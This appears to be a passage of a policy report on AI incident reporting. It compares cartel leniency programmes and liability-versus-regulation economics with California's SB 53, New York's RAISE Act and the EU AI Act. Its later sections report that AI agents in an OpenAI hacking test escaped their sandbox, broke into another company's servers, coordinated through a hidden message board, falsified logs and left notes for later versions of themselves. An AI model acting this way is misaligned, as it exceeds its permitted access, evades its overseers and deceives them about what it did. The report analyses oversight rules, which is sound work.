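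Suppose each member of a cartel expects to earn another $20 million from it, but would pay a $100 million fine if the authorities found out. The first member to confess gives up those profits and pays no fine. Staying silent is therefore worthwhile only while the chance of being caught is below 20%. A member that suspects another will confess raises its estimate of that chance, so suspicion alone can start a race to confess. Leniency also gives members a reason to keep evidence, since a confession is more useful to prosecutors when documents support it.

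The United States has had a leniency policy since 1978, but companies rarely used it because prosecutors could refuse an applicant. In August 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and possible for one that confessed later. It also protected executives who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

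A rise in applications doesn't prove that leniency reduced the number of cartels, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. The economist Nathan Miller (2009) addressed this problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*. He used every cartel prosecution that the Justice Department brought from 1985 to 2005 to measure how the number of discoveries changed after the reform. If leniency exposes more cartels, discoveries should jump at once. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their level before the reform, because fewer cartels remain to be found.

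Miller found both the jump and the later fall. He fitted a model of how cartels form and end to these counts, and estimated that the reform raised the detection rate for cartels by 62% and cut their formation rate by 59%.

As a hypothetical illustration of these estimates, suppose 100 cartels exist, the authorities catch 20 each year, and 20 new ones replace them. After the reform, the authorities would catch about 32 in the first year. But only about eight new cartels would form each year, so discoveries would eventually fall to about eight a year, with about 25 cartels still hidden. Someone who looked only at the drop in discoveries might conclude that enforcement had weakened.

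The weakness of Miller's method is that it relies on one reform in one country. During the same years, the Justice Department shifted its focus from local bid-rigging to international cartels and won much larger fines. These changes could also have affected how many cartels formed and how many the department found.

Later research partly supports this. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers*, used the different dates on which 63 countries adopted leniency laws to estimate the laws' effects. Profit margins fell after the laws passed, as one would expect if some cartels had collapsed. Companies also merged more, perhaps because a merger is a legal way to stop competing. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that Europe's first programme, from 1996, brought in information and shortened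 investigations, but he saw no clear sign that it deterred cartels. That programme offered less certain protection than the American one, which may explain the difference.

Chang and Harrington (2015) show in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* that leniency may also leave more cartels in place if officials become so busy with applicants that they stop looking for cartels themselves. A member with no fear of discovery has little reason to confess. The European Commission seems aware of this. Its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) describes screening markets for suspicious behaviour as well as waiting for confessions. In one case, it raided tyre makers because of what they had told investors on public calls, and a court upheld most of the decision that authorised the raids.

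### Could leniency work for AI hazards?

An AI developer that is the only company to know of a hazard differs from a cartel member because no competitor can confess first. Its main worry would be that its own employees might report the hazard before it does. The closest precedent may be the Environmental Protection Agency's policy of reducing fines for polluters that reported themselves, which also didn't require a company to report before others did. Most of the violations companies disclosed under that policy were minor.

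Offering immunity to the first lab to report a problem might work quite well if several labs were keeping the same secret, since they could then race to report it. For instance, they might all know that a common training method taught models to hide their mistakes, and have agreed to say nothing. But their silence would have to be illegal, because otherwise they would have no penalty to escape by reporting.

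Leniency also depends on someone knowing about the violation. Companies can hardly agree on a price unless someone at each of them knows about it, so an investigator who could read every message and question every employee would probably find most cartels. The same investigator could miss a serious AI hazard. When one of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, nobody at the company appears to have known until August, so no employee could have confessed to it before then, and staff chats from those months would presumably not have mentioned it.

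Antitrust experience is more relevant after an incident, when an investigator wants to know who saw a warning and what they did about it. At OpenAI, the investigator would need the messages that staff wrote about the security alert in June 2026. If a company's chats disappeared after 24 hours, as Google's did, investigators could still learn from the agents' logs how an attack happened, but they might find no record of why an employee let the test continue.

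## What do rules set in advance reveal that demands do not?

A demand in August came too late to change what OpenAI's staff had written down about the security alert in June. A rule set in advance could have required them to record their decision, or required the company to tell an official about the alert that month. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when such rules are worth having. They have mostly compared rules with lawsuits, but the comparison also applies to demands, because demands usually follow some harm and get much of their force from penalties that may come later.

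### Liability after harm, or regulation before it?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

When a company knows more than officials do, that favours liability, because the company can choose better precautions than an official would. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) know more than any state office about how their models behave, but their knowledge has large gaps. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems. Officials also need to know much less to require a report than to require a particular safeguard. A regulator that doesn't know how to contain an agent can still make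 every lab report each escape, and might eventually see a pattern that no single lab could.

The ability to pay matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs up safety rules. At that value, an accident that killed 65,000 people would do about $852 billion of damage, which was OpenAI's reported value in June 2026. For a start-up worth $1 billion, about 77 deaths would match the company's value. Once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, liability gives its owners no further reason to be careful.

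A developer may also escape a lawsuit, because many victims would not know that an AI agent had attacked them, or whose agent it was. If victims traced only one break-in in four to the developer, the developer would pay for about a quarter of the harm.

Administrative work is normally a drawback of regulation, since officials have to read reports about companies that are doing nothing wrong, while a court does nothing until somebody sues. The drawback is smaller here because, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies currently meet the thresholds in the main state laws. If eight developers each filed a summary every three months, an official would have 32 documents a year to read.

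So three of the four considerations favour regulating frontier AI before harm occurs. The exception is knowledge, which weighs more against rules that prescribe safeguards than against rules that require information.

Rules and demands can be combined. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better, since regulators lack information and liability misses companies that can't pay or never face a suit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, add that uncertainty about what a court will consider careless is another reason to use both.

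Suppose a lab can do a basic review of the containment of its hacking tests for $1 million or a full review for $3 million. The expected harm from escapes is $4 million after the basic review and $500,000 after the full one, so society is $1.5 million better off with the full review. But the lab pays for harm only if a court finds it negligent, and it estimates the chance of that at 40% after the basic review and zero after the full one. The basic review therefore costs the lab $2.6 million on average ($1 million plus 40% of $4 million), against $3 million for the full one, so the lab chooses the basic review.

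A rule that required the full review would correct this. Kolstad and his co-authors show that the rule can be less strict than it would need to be without liability, because liability gives companies a reason to exceed it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further assumption, which they call mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for accidents that kill or seriously injure people, because no payment fully compensates the victim.

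These papers are about precautions more than records, so they leave out a benefit of reporting. If one lab's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, other labs can fix the same flaw as soon as they hear about it, whoever was at fault.

### Can discovery do a regulator's work?

Zambrano sees discovery as a form of regulation that changes how whole industries behave, so he would weigh its cost against more than the amount in dispute. Suppose a company spends $3 million searching its records in a dispute over $500,000. That looks absurd if the lawsuit only settles a private quarrel, but reasonable if an agency would have imposed $4 million of searches to learn the same things.

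The legal scholar Martin Redish argues that using litigation procedure to regulate violates the Rules Enabling Act, which lets the Supreme Court write procedural rules but not change substantive rights. Private plaintiffs also lack the democratic mandate of an elected attorney general. Zambrano replies that Congress gave them some legitimacy by choosing to grant them this power, and that public enforcers have distorted incentives of their own.

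It is also unclear how much discovery changes behaviour. Jay Tidmarsh raised this doubt in the journal Jotwell, in a short review of a later proposal by Zambrano to make landlords and debt collectors put relevant documents in a public file. He thought the case for the proposal depended on a regulatory effect of uncertain strength.

A more basic limit for AI is that discovery requires a plaintiff who knows about some harm and has a right to sue. In September 2026, California gave that right to children harmed by breaches of a new law on companion chatbots, and to their parents, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Nobody can bring a similar case over a worrying test of an unreleased model that has not yet hurt anyone.

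### What officials receive before anyone complains

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, sets out what these large developers must do:

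- Publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new model that summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
- Send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's *internal* use of its models, normally every three months.
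- Report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

The quarterly summaries cover models that a company uses only internally, which are the hardest for a consumer protection demand to reach. Under SB 53, the state should learn about risks from these models without asking. But the company writes the summary, can propose a different schedule, and has to cover only the assessments it made. The Act doesn't give the emergency office power to demand the documents a summary is based on, and it doesn't require developers to keep their test logs. It requires them to keep only the unredacted versions of what they published, for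 five years.

SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Late amendments narrowed this protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A network engineer who noticed agents passing messages might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect one who reported a violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the same amendments removed contractors from the protection, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

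New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York still gives developers much less time than California does to report incidents. That time starts once a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's regulator can also write detailed rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

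The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU to keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Some open-source models are exempt. The Commission can request these documents and any further information it needs to check compliance, without waiting for a complaint. If the documents aren't enough, it can test the model. A developer that told the Commission it had never recorded any test results would be admitting a violation.

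| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later |
| Records created | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a registration statement | Technical documentation and a training-data summary; risk assessments and incident reports for the most powerful models |
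| Trigger for an incident report | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | Much the same | A "serious incident", such as a death or major disruption of infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who sees the records | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the emergency office sees the rest | The public sees frameworks and model reports; a financial services office sees the rest | Mainly the AI Office; the training-data summary is public |
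| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 and added a check on whether the paperwork is true. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit, according to KPMG. The state gets only the redacted copy, but the developer must keep the full audit for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards, so an investigator would know it exists and could demand it.

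Published frameworks also let outsiders with no legal power check a company. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. California does not appear to have announced any finding. Still, the group could make its accusation within days of the release, without having to wait for someone to be hurt.

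However, a filing requirement can miss smaller warnings. In the hypothetical case at the start of this report, a lab's unreleased model used a stray password in three of 200 simulated tasks. SB 53 would not require an incident report because nobody died and nothing worth $1 billion was at risk. The lab might mention this in a quarterly summary, perhaps only briefly, if it considered the finding relevant to a catastrophic risk. The documentation the EU requires should be more informative once the lab sells the model there.

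### Was a report due on the Hugging Face break-in?

A deputy director of California's emergency office said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

The Act's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has suggested that the damage came near the $1 billion threshold.

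The rest of the definition makes the answer less obvious. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board and falsified some logs. The Act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as covered by that exclusion. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. California could therefore have argued that the exclusion did not apply, though it would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

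The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name the emergency office. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual summary is not due until 2027 and will be anonymised.

A report would have been short. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have satisfied the third item with a sentence saying that agents in a hacking test had reached the internet and broken into another company's servers, which is less than it told the public on July 21.

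The main advantage of rules set in advance would have been speed. Even if the reporting period had begun only on July 21, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 24 and a 15-day deadline on August 5, while Alabama's subpoena gave OpenAI until September 14. But neither deadline would have produced a warning before the attack, because the staff who saw the June alert did not recognise it as serious. A duty to report discoveries, like a demand for records, fails if the company doesn't understand what it has found.

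SB 53 was the most relevant up-front rule in the country, but according to Mission Local it did not require reports of the other break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that summer either. California's investigation, by contrast, produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. This is a weakness of SB 53's definition more than of reporting rules in general. If the Act had covered every escape, whether or not anyone was injured, the state should have received a separate report on each one that OpenAI discovered after January 1.

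State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Some of the members of Congress who opposed it had called its concerns "hypothetical". Wiener is not neutral about his own bill, but in August OpenAI also called for a stronger law, asking California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed two bills that month that set up a state framework for independent AI audits.

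Officials may not know whether companies obey the existing rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The case against rules set in advance

Critics say that fixed rules go out of date, and SB 53 is evidence for this. It had been law for seven months when a case occurred that did not fit its definition of an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track and recommends starting with transparency instead, but the part of SB 53 that failed was a transparency rule. Any duty to report needs a description of what to report, and legislators have to write it before they have seen the incidents.

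*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the dilemma that acting early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, but says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Reports can also become empty. SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no standard for the explanation, so a company could meet much of the duty with the kind of formal paperwork that Waldman found in privacy programmes. The penalties may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to pause development at a certain danger level but can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures". The law lets companies rewrite their frameworks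 if they publish a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Competition could explain these changes as well as the law does.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these laws. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Fortune (2025) that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" and could lead to fifty sets of state rules. But a start-up that hasn't trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under the law, and one that has trained such a model but earns less than $500 million must produce only a basic model report and incident reports. McCune's point about fifty sets of rules is more serious, because a developer already has to track three reporting laws that share most of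 their wording but differ on deadlines, penalties and audits.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied much more widely. As passed, it covered businesses that use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and required developers to notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, so the state received no reports under it for at least those months. They continued to argue about whether to replace it.

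Companies can also challenge disclosure rules in court before the rules produce any information. Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative models. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. In March a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The trade-secret argument resembles the one that defeated Massachusetts's cigarette-ingredient law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. Musk's social network X won with the speech argument in 2024, when a federal appeals court sided with it against a California law that made platforms report how they moderate content such as hate speech.

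SB 53 is probably less vulnerable to the trade-secret claim because it lets developers redact secrets and, like most investigative demands, provides confidentiality for what officials receive.

The federal government also threatens state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. The order cannot displace a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law with a federal statute, or a court would have to strike it down. In August KPMG said it was not yet clear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws. SB 53 leaves some room for compromise, because California may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. Alabama's deceptive trade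 practices law would be a less likely target, because it has no provisions on AI.

### What a demand can reach

SB 53 took effect almost a year after legislators introduced it in January 2025, while Alabama sent its subpoena thirty days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. An investigator can also write questions after learning what went wrong. Alabama asked about notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves, which legislators in 2025 probably would not have included in a list of reportable events. If the answers raise a new question, the investigator can send another demand the next week.

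A demand also puts no burden on the companies that don't receive one. Under a law like SB 53, ten developers with no known incidents would still file frameworks, model reports and a combined forty summaries a year. Whether this work is wasted depends on how many of the ten have had incidents that no outsider noticed.

The biggest difference is that under SB 53 the state and the public receive only what the company wrote for them, with time to choose its words, while Alabama's subpoena also covers records that employees and software produced during the test. For example, no filing requirement in California, New York or Illinois would make a company hand over a message in which an engineer asked why the test was still running.

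Enforcing SB 53 itself requires someone to collect such messages. The law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will investigate every serious alert, it may well repeat the promise in its quarterly summary. To find out whether staff kept the promise in June, California's attorney general would have to demand the alerts and what staff wrote about them.
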